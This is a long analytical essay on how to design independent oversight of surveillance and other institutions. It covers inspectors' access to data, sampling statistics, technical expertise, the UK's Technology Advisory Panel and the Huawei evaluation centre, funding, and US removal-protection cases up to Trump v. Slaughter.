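Every overseer of the NSA's telephone-records programme missed the alert list because all of them relied on the agency to describe its own system. To avoid this, whoever designs the oversight has to decide what the overseer can see without the institution's help, and who will understand it. European governments have generally given their overseers that access, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) listed a lack of technical expertise among those overseers' biggest challenges.

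### Four levels of access

An access right can mean anything from an invitation to a briefing to a password for the institution's databases.

| Level of access | What the overseer gets | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | The institution's own account | Anything the briefer leaves out, gets wrong or doesn't know |
| Documents on request | The files the overseer asks for | Files the overseer has never heard of, or that the institution calls irrelevant |
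| Samples | Records that the overseer picks from a full list | Rare faults, and anything missing from the list |
| Direct login | The ability to search live systems | Data held elsewhere, events that the logs don't record, and faults the inspector doesn't recognise |

A briefing is a reasonable way to learn how a system is supposed to work, and the alert list came to light at one, but it is a poor way to check a disputed fact. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had given false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent to IPCO, the British commissioner's office. IPCO said MI5 had "misled" it into changing a draft report, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*.

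An overseer needs to know which documents to request. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a dispute with the Foreign Office that began only because officials had mentioned certain documents in applications that IPCO could see. The applications were for authority to carry out activities overseas that would otherwise be unlawful. IPCO asked for the documents after an inspection in November 2023. The Foreign Office refused, and in July 2024 the foreign secretary upheld the refusal, saying that the documents were outside the commissioner's remit and that a summary of his conclusions "struck the right balance". No public authority had refused the commissioner a document before. He made a formal demand under his legal powers, and the next foreign secretary released the documents in September.

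IPCO holds that the overseer must decide which documents are relevant. This is surely right, because an institution that decides relevance can end an inquiry by defining relevance narrowly. But a legal power to demand documents would not have helped if the applications had never mentioned them. Such a power also does little when an office replies that it has nothing relevant, as happened to Fox, the American inspector general.

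Direct login removes most of these obstacles, and it is becoming easier to provide. IPCO first inspected police records remotely in early 2025, and expects the technology to reduce travel and let inspectors examine several forces at once. However, a login shows inspectors only what is on the central system, not what is stored on portable devices. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their memory sticks, tablets and laptops, and both agencies were unable to find a considerable number of them. Most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN, but some may have held top-secret material. The institution may also be able to watch the inspector's searches, as the Senate's staff discovered at the CIA.

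### Germany's dispute over the American search terms

Sometimes the institution holds information that belongs to somebody else. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, ran a listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria with the NSA. The NSA supplied search terms, known as selectors, which the station's equipment used to pick out matching communications. Their agreement protected Germans and allowed spying on European targets only for certain serious threats. The BND filtered out search terms that broke these rules, some before use and some afterwards.

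In March 2014 the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry into the NSA's activities. The committee asked to see the rejected terms. The government asked the United States for permission, did not get it, and refused the committee's request in June 2015. It offered instead to let an independent expert read the list and report back. The committee's majority, which came from the governing parties, accepted the offer and proposed Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge. The opposition boycotted his work after the first meeting.

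Will (2016), in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, interviewed Graulich about the job. The government appointed and paid him under a contract that guaranteed his freedom from instructions. He examined nearly 40,000 rejected search terms and found that 22,024 targeted governments and public bodies in EU countries. Another 4,971 targeted people or organisations in Germany with constitutional protection. There were fewer targets than these figures suggest, because each target might have 10 to 25 search terms. Graulich still called the spying on European governments a serious breach of the agreement.

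The opposition had good reason to be dissatisfied. According to Jungle World, Martina Renner of the Left party complained that the government wanted parliament to trust its expert more than elected members. Graulich had relied on the BND's own technicians to understand the material. He also wrote three versions of his report, and only the longest, which went to the government, analyzed the search terms in detail.

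Intelligence services share information on the understanding that the recipient will not pass it to a third party without consent, and the United States regarded the Bundestag committee as a third party. The German government argued that if it ignored this, the Americans would share less, and that Germany depended on their intelligence to detect terrorism. Graulich added that his 262-page public report gave people a detailed account of NSA material without anyone having to leak it.

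Two opposition parties took the government to court and lost. In its *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament's right to evidence covered the list in principle, and that a promise to a foreign government could not override a constitutional right. It also found that Graulich's report had not satisfied parliament's right, because he was not working as part of the committee. But the court considered the government's fear of losing American cooperation reasonable, and said judges could review such forecasts only to a limited extent. It decided that the government's interest in secrecy outweighed parliament's interest in the list, partly because the government had told the committee as much as it could without disclosing the secrets. It thought the names of the targets were mainly of general political interest.

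The court's reasoning is fairly convincing on whether the NSA had broken the agreement, since Graulich settled that with totals that named no one. It is less convincing on whether the BND had protected Germans properly. The rejected terms are the ones the BND's filter caught. Any it missed would have been among the terms still in use, which Graulich did not examine. He said the committee had asked only for the rejected ones, so the opposition cannot blame the government alone for this gap.

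The government also refused the list to the G 10 Commission, which approves surveillance of communications that the German constitution protects. The commission sued too, but the court's *Beschluss des Zweiten Senats vom 20. September 2016* (2016) held that it had no standing. *Streit um NSA-Selektorenlisten* (2016), a commentary in Verfassungsblog, argued that this weakened control of the executive. An access right is worth much less if the overseer cannot enforce it in court.

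The best time to settle such a dispute is before any information arrives. A government could insist that its agreements with foreign services treat named domestic overseers as part of the receiving state. Some partners would refuse, but the government would at least know what it was giving up.

### How many records an inspector has to read

Many inspections consist of reading a sample of records. Suppose that a fraction *p* of an institution's records is faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample includes at least one fault is therefore:

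1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one record in 1,000 is faulty, an inspector who reads 100 has less than a 10% chance of finding a fault. For a 95% chance, the inspector must read about 3,000. The table is based on an assumed rate of 84 records a day, or seven hours of reading at five minutes per record.

| Faulty records | Records to read for a 95% chance of including a fault | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4 |
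| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 357 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of records needed is three divided by *p*, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find. Five minutes per record is optimistic for complicated files. At 20 minutes each, the 2,995 records would take 143 days.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every fault. A less skilled inspector who notices only half of them needs to read about 6,000 records instead of 3,000. Even then, the sample would probably contain too few faults to show what caused them.

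Rare but serious faults are hard to find by reading random files. British authorities obtained 345,567 authorisations for communications data, such as records of who called whom, in 2024. If one in 10,000 were badly wrong, about 35 investigations would be affected, but an inspector would need well over a year to find even one this way. A computer can check every record in the time it takes to read a few files, if somebody can write the rule as a query. For instance, it can list all the data that an agency has kept past its deletion date, or every search the agency made without a matching approval.

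Searching the whole system also helps find common faults outside the sample, such as the unapproved numbers on the NSA's alert list. Comparing the numbers the software was using with those officials had approved would have revealed this fault at once.

A search can find applications that state no justification, but a person has to judge whether a stated justification is any good. A sensible inspector would use searches to check the rules that a computer can test, and read a random sample of records to check the rest. The institution should not learn in advance which records are in the sample. Inspectors can also read cases that look suspicious, and IPCO is building a feature that lets its judges flag warrants for inspectors to read. These cases are worth reading, but inspectors can learn little from them about how common faults are overall.

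More thorough checking will make an institution look worse at first. In 2024, MI5 reported 113 errors in its use of bulk personal datasets, which hold information on large numbers of people, up from 43 the year before. IPCO attributed the rise to stricter auditing of the reasons staff recorded for examining the data, and said most of the errors were typing mistakes. An overseer that treated the higher figure as evidence of worse conduct would discourage the agency from looking for errors.

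### Where to find technologists

An overseer can employ its own technologists, appoint a panel of part-time experts, hire contractors, or borrow staff (secondees) from another organisation.

| Source of skill | Main cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Staff technologists | Salaries that compete with industry, and long waits for security clearance | They may have worked for the institution, or hope to |
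| Standing panel | Modest fees, but members have little time for inspections | Members may have other jobs in the same field |
| Contractors | High daily rates, and their knowledge leaves with them | They want the contract renewed, and may want the institution's business too |
| Secondees | Low, because someone else has trained them | They expect to return to their employer, which may be the institution under review |

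Permanent staff are usually the best choice for the core work, because they can learn an institution's systems over several years and go back to check whether it has fixed a problem. Contractors suit a single job, such as testing a new system. An overseer that is short of money may want to use secondees, but they should at least not inspect their own employer.

Graulich defended his use of BND technicians by saying that only intelligence services understand the technology of signals intelligence, and that nobody had suggested an alternative. His argument has some merit, since few people learn the subject anywhere else. But the finding about email subject lines in Norway suggests that an overseer can develop enough expertise to challenge a service. According to press reports, Graulich had four months, which is too little time to build a team.

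Security clearance gives the institution some influence over whom the overseer can hire. IPCO once chose Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations, with support from former police and intelligence officers. MI5 objected that his work with privacy groups raised doubts about whether he could be trusted with secrets, and the Home Office refused him clearance. Computer Weekly reports that a court found the refusal unfair, but by then IPCO had abandoned the appointment. An overseer should be able to appeal quickly to someone independent when the institution it inspects objects to a candidate.

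Some rules define expertise in a way that excludes technologists. A 2015 Slovak law set up a commission to supervise the use of surveillance technology and required it to include two independent experts, each with at least ten years' experience as a police officer, prosecutor, judge or intelligence officer.

### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave Britain's commissioner a standing Technology Advisory Panel. It advises the commissioner and the judges who approve warrants on how technology is changing and how to use surveillance powers while intruding less on privacy. The panel has no power to make decisions, and its advice doesn't bind the judges, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page.

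The panel's chair, Muffy Calder, is a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow. She told Computer Weekly that members often help inspectors phrase a question or understand the answer. In 2024 panel members joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ, two police forces and the National Crime Agency. They also helped IPCO work out which uses of AI it should oversee, such as tools that analyse intercepted data.

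They have very little time for this work. IPCO contracts each member for 20 days a year, so the six members had 120 days between them in 2025, although Calder says she works more than her 20. They divide their work roughly equally between advising the judges, joining inspections and following new technology. That leaves about 40 days for inspections, fewer than the 48 days that IPCO's inspectors spent at MI5 alone in 2019. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024.

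The judges can also choose not to consult the panel. In January 2025 the home secretary reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption service from Britain. According to Computer Weekly, the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is understood to have approved the order without consulting the panel. IPCO will not confirm that the order exists. Calder could not discuss the case, but said that the panel is heard and that nobody has ignored its advice in her time. Even so, it would be reasonable to require the judges to consult the panel about any order that could affect the security of millions of people.

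Critics also think the panel is too close to the agencies. IPCO does not advertise the posts, and the commissioner appoints members on the chair's advice. In 2025 three of the six members were academics, and the others came from the intelligence services or the defence industry. At least two had worked for GCHQ. Another ran a company whose services included supporting law enforcement and national security, though he has also worked for privacy groups.

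Calder replies that members are there for their expertise and do not represent anyone. Former insiders can be useful because they know where an agency keeps its data and which explanations to doubt. A bigger worry is that the panel has never used its legal power to demand information, and that Calder describes its relationship with the agencies as one of trust. MI5's record with IPCO suggests that the panel should check more of what the agencies tell it. Ian Brown, a privacy consultant, has proposed that members give evidence to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in private if necessary. This would let someone outside IPCO find out whether the judges follow the panel's advice.

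### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre had far more technical staff than the panel. Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment. In November 2010 it opened the centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about the company's role in the country's networks. The centre's work was almost entirely hands-on, with engineers examining Huawei's source code and testing its products for security flaws.

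Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and funded it through a budget the two agreed each year. The government controlled most other aspects of the centre. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sponsored the staff's security clearances and approved the list of products to test. All staff needed the highest level of clearance, which usually took six months to get. In one year, three recruits failed to get it and had to leave.

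An oversight board set up in 2014 supervised the centre and reported to the prime minister's national security adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments, and the telephone companies BT and Vodafone. The board tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Every year the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre, and the firm found no major concerns.

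The HCSEC Oversight Board said in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board could give "only limited assurance" of this.

First, the engineers could not prove that they were inspecting the right software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program turns it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. To check that the two match, an engineer builds a binary from the source code and compares it with the one in the network. Huawei's process did not reliably produce the same binary from the same code, so a mismatch did not show that the engineers had the wrong source code. The company had also been sending the centre only part of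 its code. After months of work on four products, the engineers could reproduce the released version of only one, which no British operator had yet installed.

The second reason was that some Huawei products contained software from other suppliers who would stop supporting it in 2020, although Huawei planned to support the products for longer. Some of this software was critical to security. NCSC staff discovered the problem in September 2017, when they visited Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen to discuss something else.

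"Limited assurance" therefore described how much the board could confirm, and did not mean that the engineers had found a secret way for China to enter British networks. Li and Soo wrote in the South China Morning Post that the board's 2019 report described further serious engineering problems but did not blame them on Chinese state interference. An embedded assessment of an AI developer would need a similar check that the company releases the same model the assessors tested.

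The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and evaluated 42 products that year. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei had made limited progress on the problems from the previous year. The board again gave only limited assurance and said it had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its plans to fix the underlying defects. It also said this did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than the year before.

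These reports are good evidence that an overseer can criticise the company that pays for it. The government's control over senior appointments and the choice of products probably mattered more than who funded the centre. Huawei also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since closing the centre would have put its British sales at risk. The centre's technical skill was just as important, because nobody could have found the mismatched binaries by interviewing managers or reading their policies.

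The arrangement still had weaknesses. The centre's engineers helped Huawei fix its software and then had to judge whether the fixes were good enough. The NCSC helped run the scheme, chaired the board and assessed the engineers' competence. Ernst & Young could have provided an independent view, but its audit covered neither the quality of the technical work nor whether the scheme was a good idea.

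The centre's findings also did not stop anyone from using the equipment. One British telephone company installed a text-messaging system despite the problems the engineers had found. The company was supposed to upgrade to a version the centre could evaluate, but a year later it had not.

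## Securing appointment, budget and tenure

Even a skilled overseer with full access can lose its independence if the wrong people choose its members, set its budget or can dismiss its staff. Huawei paid for its evaluation centre but did not control the senior appointments, which suggests that an overseer can remain independent despite one of these weaknesses if it avoids the others.

To decide whether a tribunal is independent, the European Court of Human Rights looks at how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body appears independent. In *Campbell and Fell v. United Kingdom* (1984), a case about prison disciplinary boards, the court applied this test and did not require a written rule against dismissal, provided that ministers did not remove members in practice. In surveillance cases it also asks whether the overseer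 is independent of the people doing the surveillance and has enough power and competence to control them. Funding is not a named criterion, though a budget cut is an obvious form of outside pressure.

### Appointment

The usual safeguard is to require political rivals to agree on the members, as Austria does with a two-thirds vote in parliament. The United States relies more on quotas. The law limits each party to three seats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and requires the president to consult the other party's leaders before filling that party's seats. Consulting them is a weaker safeguard than needing their votes, because the president can listen to them and then pick someone more agreeable.

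The length of terms also affects how many seats one government can fill. If a board's terms are evenly staggered and last *L* years each, a government that lasts *T* years can fill *T*/*L* of the seats. Terms must therefore last more than twice as long as a government to keep it from filling half the seats.

| US body | Members | Length of term | Share of seats that come up in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
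| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 29% |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 57% |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 5 | 6 years | 67% |

Resignations push the real share higher. Members who hope for a second term also have a reason to please whoever grants it, so one long term is safer than two short ones, although a bad appointment then lasts longer.

A government can get round all of these rules by appointing nobody. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, has five seats and normally needs three members to act. By June 2026 it had been down to one member for nearly a year, according to Mondaq's *No Quorum No More* (2026). The Senate had let one nomination lapse and had not acted on another since February. The commission could keep working without any change in the law because its last two members had delegated nearly all of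 its authority to the chairman in August 2025, during a six-month period when the law let two members act.

It is easy to count how many days each seat has been empty and check whether the opposition's seats stay empty longest, which would suggest that the government is leaving them vacant deliberately. A law can let members stay on until a successor arrives. In many countries it could also let parliament fill a seat that the government has left empty for six months, although the US Constitution would make that difficult for senior posts.

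### Money

An overseer's money should come from someone other than the institution or the ministers it reviews. The budget should also cover several years, so that nobody can cut it in response to an unwelcome report. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, goes further and sets its own budget without congressional control. Most review bodies could not copy it, because they have no income of their own. If they charged the institution fees, they would come to depend on it, a problem that also arises when AI companies pay their own assessors.

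Governments seldom need to cut an overseer's budget openly to weaken it. They can freeze the budget while the institution grows, or approve new posts and then delay recruitment, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee found. The overseer's budget as a share of the institution's spending is therefore more informative than the budget alone. An overseer with £4 million to review agencies that spend £4 billion has 0.1% of their budget. If the agencies' spending rises to £7 billion and the overseer's budget stays the same, its share falls below 0.06%.

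A law could set the overseer's budget as a fixed share of the institution's, but the overseer would then gain financially from the institution's growth. It would be safer for the overseer to publish its budget request and for parliament to decide on it, so that anyone could compare the request with the amount granted.

### Dismissal

Removal protection lets a government dismiss an office-holder only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little value in the NSA's telephone-records programme, shows what can happen when a statute leaves this protection unclear.

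On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board whom Trump had nominated in 2018, and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and Trump dismissed them along with a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The dismissals left the board with one member, two short of the three it needs for a quorum.

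A board without a quorum cannot vote, so it cannot adopt a report or open a new inquiry. The remaining member and the staff can still read files, talk to agencies and continue work the board has already approved, but anything they publish carries only their own authority. The National Labor Relations Board, another American body, which handles disputes between employers and workers, has prepared for this problem. When it regained its quorum in 2026, it announced that its regional directors could keep using their delegated powers if it lost the quorum again, Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reported. A review body could similarly authorise its staff in advance to continue inspections and publish the results. It would be wiser to give this authority to career staff than to a chair whom the government chooses.

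LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list sixteen years earlier, ruled the dismissals unlawful. The board's statute has no provision on removal, but he inferred that Congress had meant to protect the members from it. Otherwise, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

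The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It reasoned that the members report only to the president, who can remove such officials at will unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Courts had occasionally inferred protection from removal when a statute was silent, but only for bodies that judge cases, whereas this board analyses and advises. The judges also thought it disruptive to make a president work with people he had removed. LeBlanc and Felten objected that their removal left the board unable to do its job. The court replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about two other boards and had still let those dismissals stand for the time being.

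The appeals court then put the case on hold to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and heard argument in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intentions by moving the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting the clause under which members served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The Justice Department finds it implausible that Congress created removal protection when it rewrote the statute in 2007 (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025). Each side can cite the statute's silence on removal, and Congress could have prevented the dispute by adding a sentence that specified whether the president may remove members at will.

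The suspension keeps both men out of office until the appeals court rules. Felten's right to serve ran out in January 2026, so he could not return even if they win. LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, but he could not restore the quorum without new appointments. An unlawful dismissal can thus achieve its purpose because the courts are slow. A good statute would let members keep working while a court considers their case.

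### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices. The law let the president remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats without alleging any of these grounds, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

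The Supreme Court upheld the same law in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, on the theory that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used no executive power. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC plainly uses executive power, because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on the government's behalf. The president must therefore be able to remove its commissioners at will.

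Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, and that other officials use it only on the president's behalf. If a commissioner with removal protection uses that power badly, voters cannot remove the commissioner, and the president can truthfully say that the decision was someone else's. If the president can dismiss the commissioner, the public knows "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts also quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing the executive tends to conceal faults. The NSA's overseers had a similar problem when each branch of government cited the others' approval of the telephone programme.

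An agency independent of the president is still subject to politics. Congress controls most agencies' money and powers, so protecting officials from the president makes them more responsive to legislators. Roberts cited a 2001 article on this point by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. He added that the opposing view had no obvious limit. If Congress could protect the FTC's leaders whenever it thought this reasonable, it could do the same for the leaders of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department, leaving an elected president with little to run.

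Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution does not mention a general power of removal, and that Congress had built dozens of agencies relying on the 1935 decision. Her most important point for review bodies is that a president who can dismiss members at will can defeat a party quota by firing everyone from the other party, cut short a long fixed term, and leave a commission with only its chair. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. The privacy board's history supports her, since its quota and six-year terms did not stop the president from removing all three Democrats at once.

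### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. She denies the allegations. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause".

The Supreme Court accepted by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that this protection is constitutional. The majority relied on history, because the country's first national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control. Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why monetary policy should be the one exception. A new review body couldn't rely on the same history.

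The ruling is still useful to anyone drafting removal protection. The court rejected the government's claim that courts cannot review a president's finding of cause, and held that the cause must be unfitness for the post, not a president's wish for someone "more congenial". Governors must also get an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before a president dismisses them. Without such limits, Roberts wrote, any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

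But the court did not say who should hold the hearing. In October 2026 Trump appointed three officials from his own administration to a committee to examine the allegations. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of its closed hearing. Cook has refused to take part unless the process changes. According to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*, her lawyer objects that one of the officials has already commented on her case, and that she would have to hand over documents at once but would see the White House's only a week before the hearing. Whether or not the mortgage allegations are true, the person who wants a member removed should not choose who judges the case. Britain avoids this for its Investigatory Powers Commissioner by normally requiring a vote of both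 Houses of Parliament for removal.

### What is left for an American review body

In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be subject to the president's removal power, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. He distinguished the power to sue from powers merely to investigate and inform.

| Kind of body | Example | Position after *Slaughter* |
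|---|---|---|
| Regulator that makes binding rules, imposes penalties or sues for the government | FTC, or a federal body that licensed AI developers | The president can dismiss its leaders at will |
| Advisory expert board inside the executive branch | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Uncertain, even if Congress wrote clear protection into the statute |
| Investigative body inside the legislative branch | Government Accountability Office | Probably safe, if it only investigates and reports |
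| Specialist court outside the ordinary judiciary | Tax Court | The Supreme Court left the question open |

The privacy board's lack of power has hurt its members so far, because the appeals court would infer protection from removal only for a body that judges cases. After *Slaughter*, the same weakness may become their best defence, since a board that can only investigate and advise seems to use little executive power. But Congress placed the board in the executive branch, and the board advises the president as well as Congress, so the court could decide that the president is entitled to choose his own advisers.

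A body inside the legislative branch avoids most of this difficulty. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion leaves the status of such bodies open. But they cannot regulate, because the court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. In the United States, therefore, the more a review body can order people to do, the less Congress can protect its members' tenure. Even secure tenure does not guarantee access, as the Government Accountability Office's long absence from the CIA shows.

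The law is less settled for bodies that judge disputes. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the president could dismiss members of the labor board and of a board that hears civil servants' appeals. The Supreme Court declined to hear a former member's challenge the day after *Slaughter*, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The justices also did not decide how far Congress may protect officials below the top level from dismissal. That question matters to an overseer because a president who cannot easily remove its members might try to remove its chief investigator.

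The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a minority-party vote, before a commission acts. These rules make sense for a regulator because they stop a president from using it with only one party's members. They are a poor fit for a review body, since a government under investigation may be happy for it to stop working. A review body should need few votes to open an inquiry or publish its findings, and members who disagree can publish a dissent.

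### Who reviews the reviewers?

Roberts's argument is strongest for officials who can fine a company or write a rule, and weaker for a body that can only report. If such a body criticises a surveillance programme, the president can still continue it, and voters still know whom to blame. Letting the president dismiss the critics would give voters less information to judge him by.

An overseer must still answer to someone. It chooses whom to investigate, it can waste money or grow lazy, and a mistaken report can end a career, as happened to the officials whom Denmark's oversight board accused. Several checks can address these problems without giving the government control over the findings.

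Fixed terms let a parliament replace a poor member on a known date, which makes it harder to disguise a punishment as routine turnover. But that date may be years away. Publishing an overseer's methods allows scrutiny sooner. Even when its findings are secret, an overseer can usually explain how it picks cases, how large its samples are and which facts it takes on trust. Outsiders can then criticise the work much as they would a scientific study whose raw data they couldn't see.

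Peer review goes deeper because the reviewers can read the secret files, as Norway's evaluation panel did in 2016 when it examined 200 of the EOS Committee's cases. In a stricter version, experienced overseers from elsewhere would re-examine a random sample of closed cases without knowing the original conclusions, then publish how often their own conclusions matched. People from the institution under review can help explain the files, but they should not hold a majority on the panel.

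Courts are better suited to protecting individuals. Anyone a report criticises should be able to respond before publication, and a court should be able to correct an overseer that exceeds its powers. Judges should not rewrite a finding just because they would have reached a different one. Appeals also need a short deadline, or the institution could use them to delay a report until nobody cares about it.

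Each of these checks can cover a different part of the job, so they do not require an endless series of overseers. An auditor can examine the spending, a court can review legality and a peer panel can assess the quality of the work, while parliament decides whether the body is worth keeping. None of them needs the power to dismiss a member for reaching an unpopular conclusion.

### A checklist for any statute

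| Look in the law for | Then check in practice |
|---|---|
| Whether more than one party must consent to each appointment | Whether opposition parties chose the members who sit in their seats |
| Terms more than twice as long as a government's, with no reappointment | How many of the current members one government appointed |
| A deadline for filling empty seats, and someone else who can fill them | How long each seat has been empty, and whose seats they are |
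| A budget that neither the institution nor its ministers control | The budget as a share of the institution's spending, and the number of vacant posts |
| The causes for dismissal, in plain words | How many members left early, and what reasons anyone gave |
| An independent person or body to judge whether there is cause | Whether that judge had already taken a side |
| A right to stay in post during a court challenge | How long the last challenge took, compared with the time left in the member's term |
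| What the staff may do without a quorum | The date of the last inspection and the last published report |
| Whether the constitution allows this protection for a body with these powers | Whether a court has tested it |
| Regular outside evaluation of the overseer's work | When the last one took place, and whether anyone published it |

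## Deciding what the overseer may do, and when

An overseer needs some way to act on its findings, even if nobody can dismiss its members. Lawmakers can choose from five main powers, and many overseers hold more than one.

| Power | What the overseer can do | How the institution or its ministers can blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend a change | Ignore the advice |
| Publish | Tell parliament or the public | Delay the report, or cut it on security grounds |
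| Require a reply | Make a minister or agency answer a recommendation formally | Send an answer with nothing in it |
| Order a correction | Make the institution stop an activity or delete data | Appeal, or hide the activity until it is over |
| Refuse permission | Prevent an activity from starting | Describe it misleadingly, or claim an emergency |

The power to require a reply suits unelected experts because it leaves the decision to someone with more authority. Switzerland's overseer cannot bind the intelligence service, but it can make the federal government look into a rejected recommendation, according to the EOS Committee's overview of foreign oversight bodies. France's commission can go further by asking the prime minister to stop an operation and, if the prime minister refuses, taking the matter to the highest administrative court.

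A stronger power is not always better. Members who can stop an operation may share the blame if an attack follows, which gives them a reason to hesitate, while an adviser can be blunter.

### Approving a plan and reviewing what happened

Prior authorisation is approval an institution must obtain before it begins an activity. It makes officials explain their plans before they have any results to defend, and it can prevent irreversible harm. In 2019 a Dutch board refused to let the intelligence services hack a company for information about millions of its customers (DutchNews.nl, *Security service monitor rejects bulk hack request involving millions of names*, 2019). An inspector who objected after the hack might have had the data deleted, but officers would still have known what they had read.

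The weakness of prior authorisation is that the approver judges a plan from a description that may be wrong, as the NSA's account of its alert list was.

In after-the-fact review, a reviewer examines an activity that is under way or finished. The reviewer can compare the plan with the logs and find things that nobody asked permission to do. But the review may come too late, and reviewers usually have time to check only a sample.

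A body that approved an operation may also be a poor judge of it later. If the operation went wrong, its members may have to admit that they should have refused it. They first learned about it from the agency's application, so they may look for the risks the agency mentioned and miss the others. Even if someone else does the review, the approvers need its findings, because they will keep making the same mistakes if they never hear how operations turned out.

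### The Dutch approval board

The Netherlands has separate bodies for approving intelligence operations and reviewing them. When the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) or the military one (MIVD) wants to hack a computer or tap a line, a minister must first agree. The request then goes to the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), a board of two members with broad judicial experience and one with technical expertise. If TIB finds the minister's permission unlawful, the operation cannot go ahead. A second body, the Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten (CTIVD), reviews what the services do during and after an operation.

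TIB asks whether the operation is necessary, whether the intrusion is proportionate to the aim, whether a milder method would work, whether the service has aimed it as narrowly as possible, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. Permission usually lasts three months. To renew it, the service must apply again and report what the operation has produced, so TIB does get some feedback. The TIB annual report for 2025 gives these figures:

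| Requests in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 4,615 | 100% |
| Refused | 206 | 4.5% |
| Still without approval after any changes | 60 | 1.3% |

The services won approval for most of the refused requests by revising them, for example to hack fewer targets. TIB decided about 96% of all requests within a week of the minister's permission.

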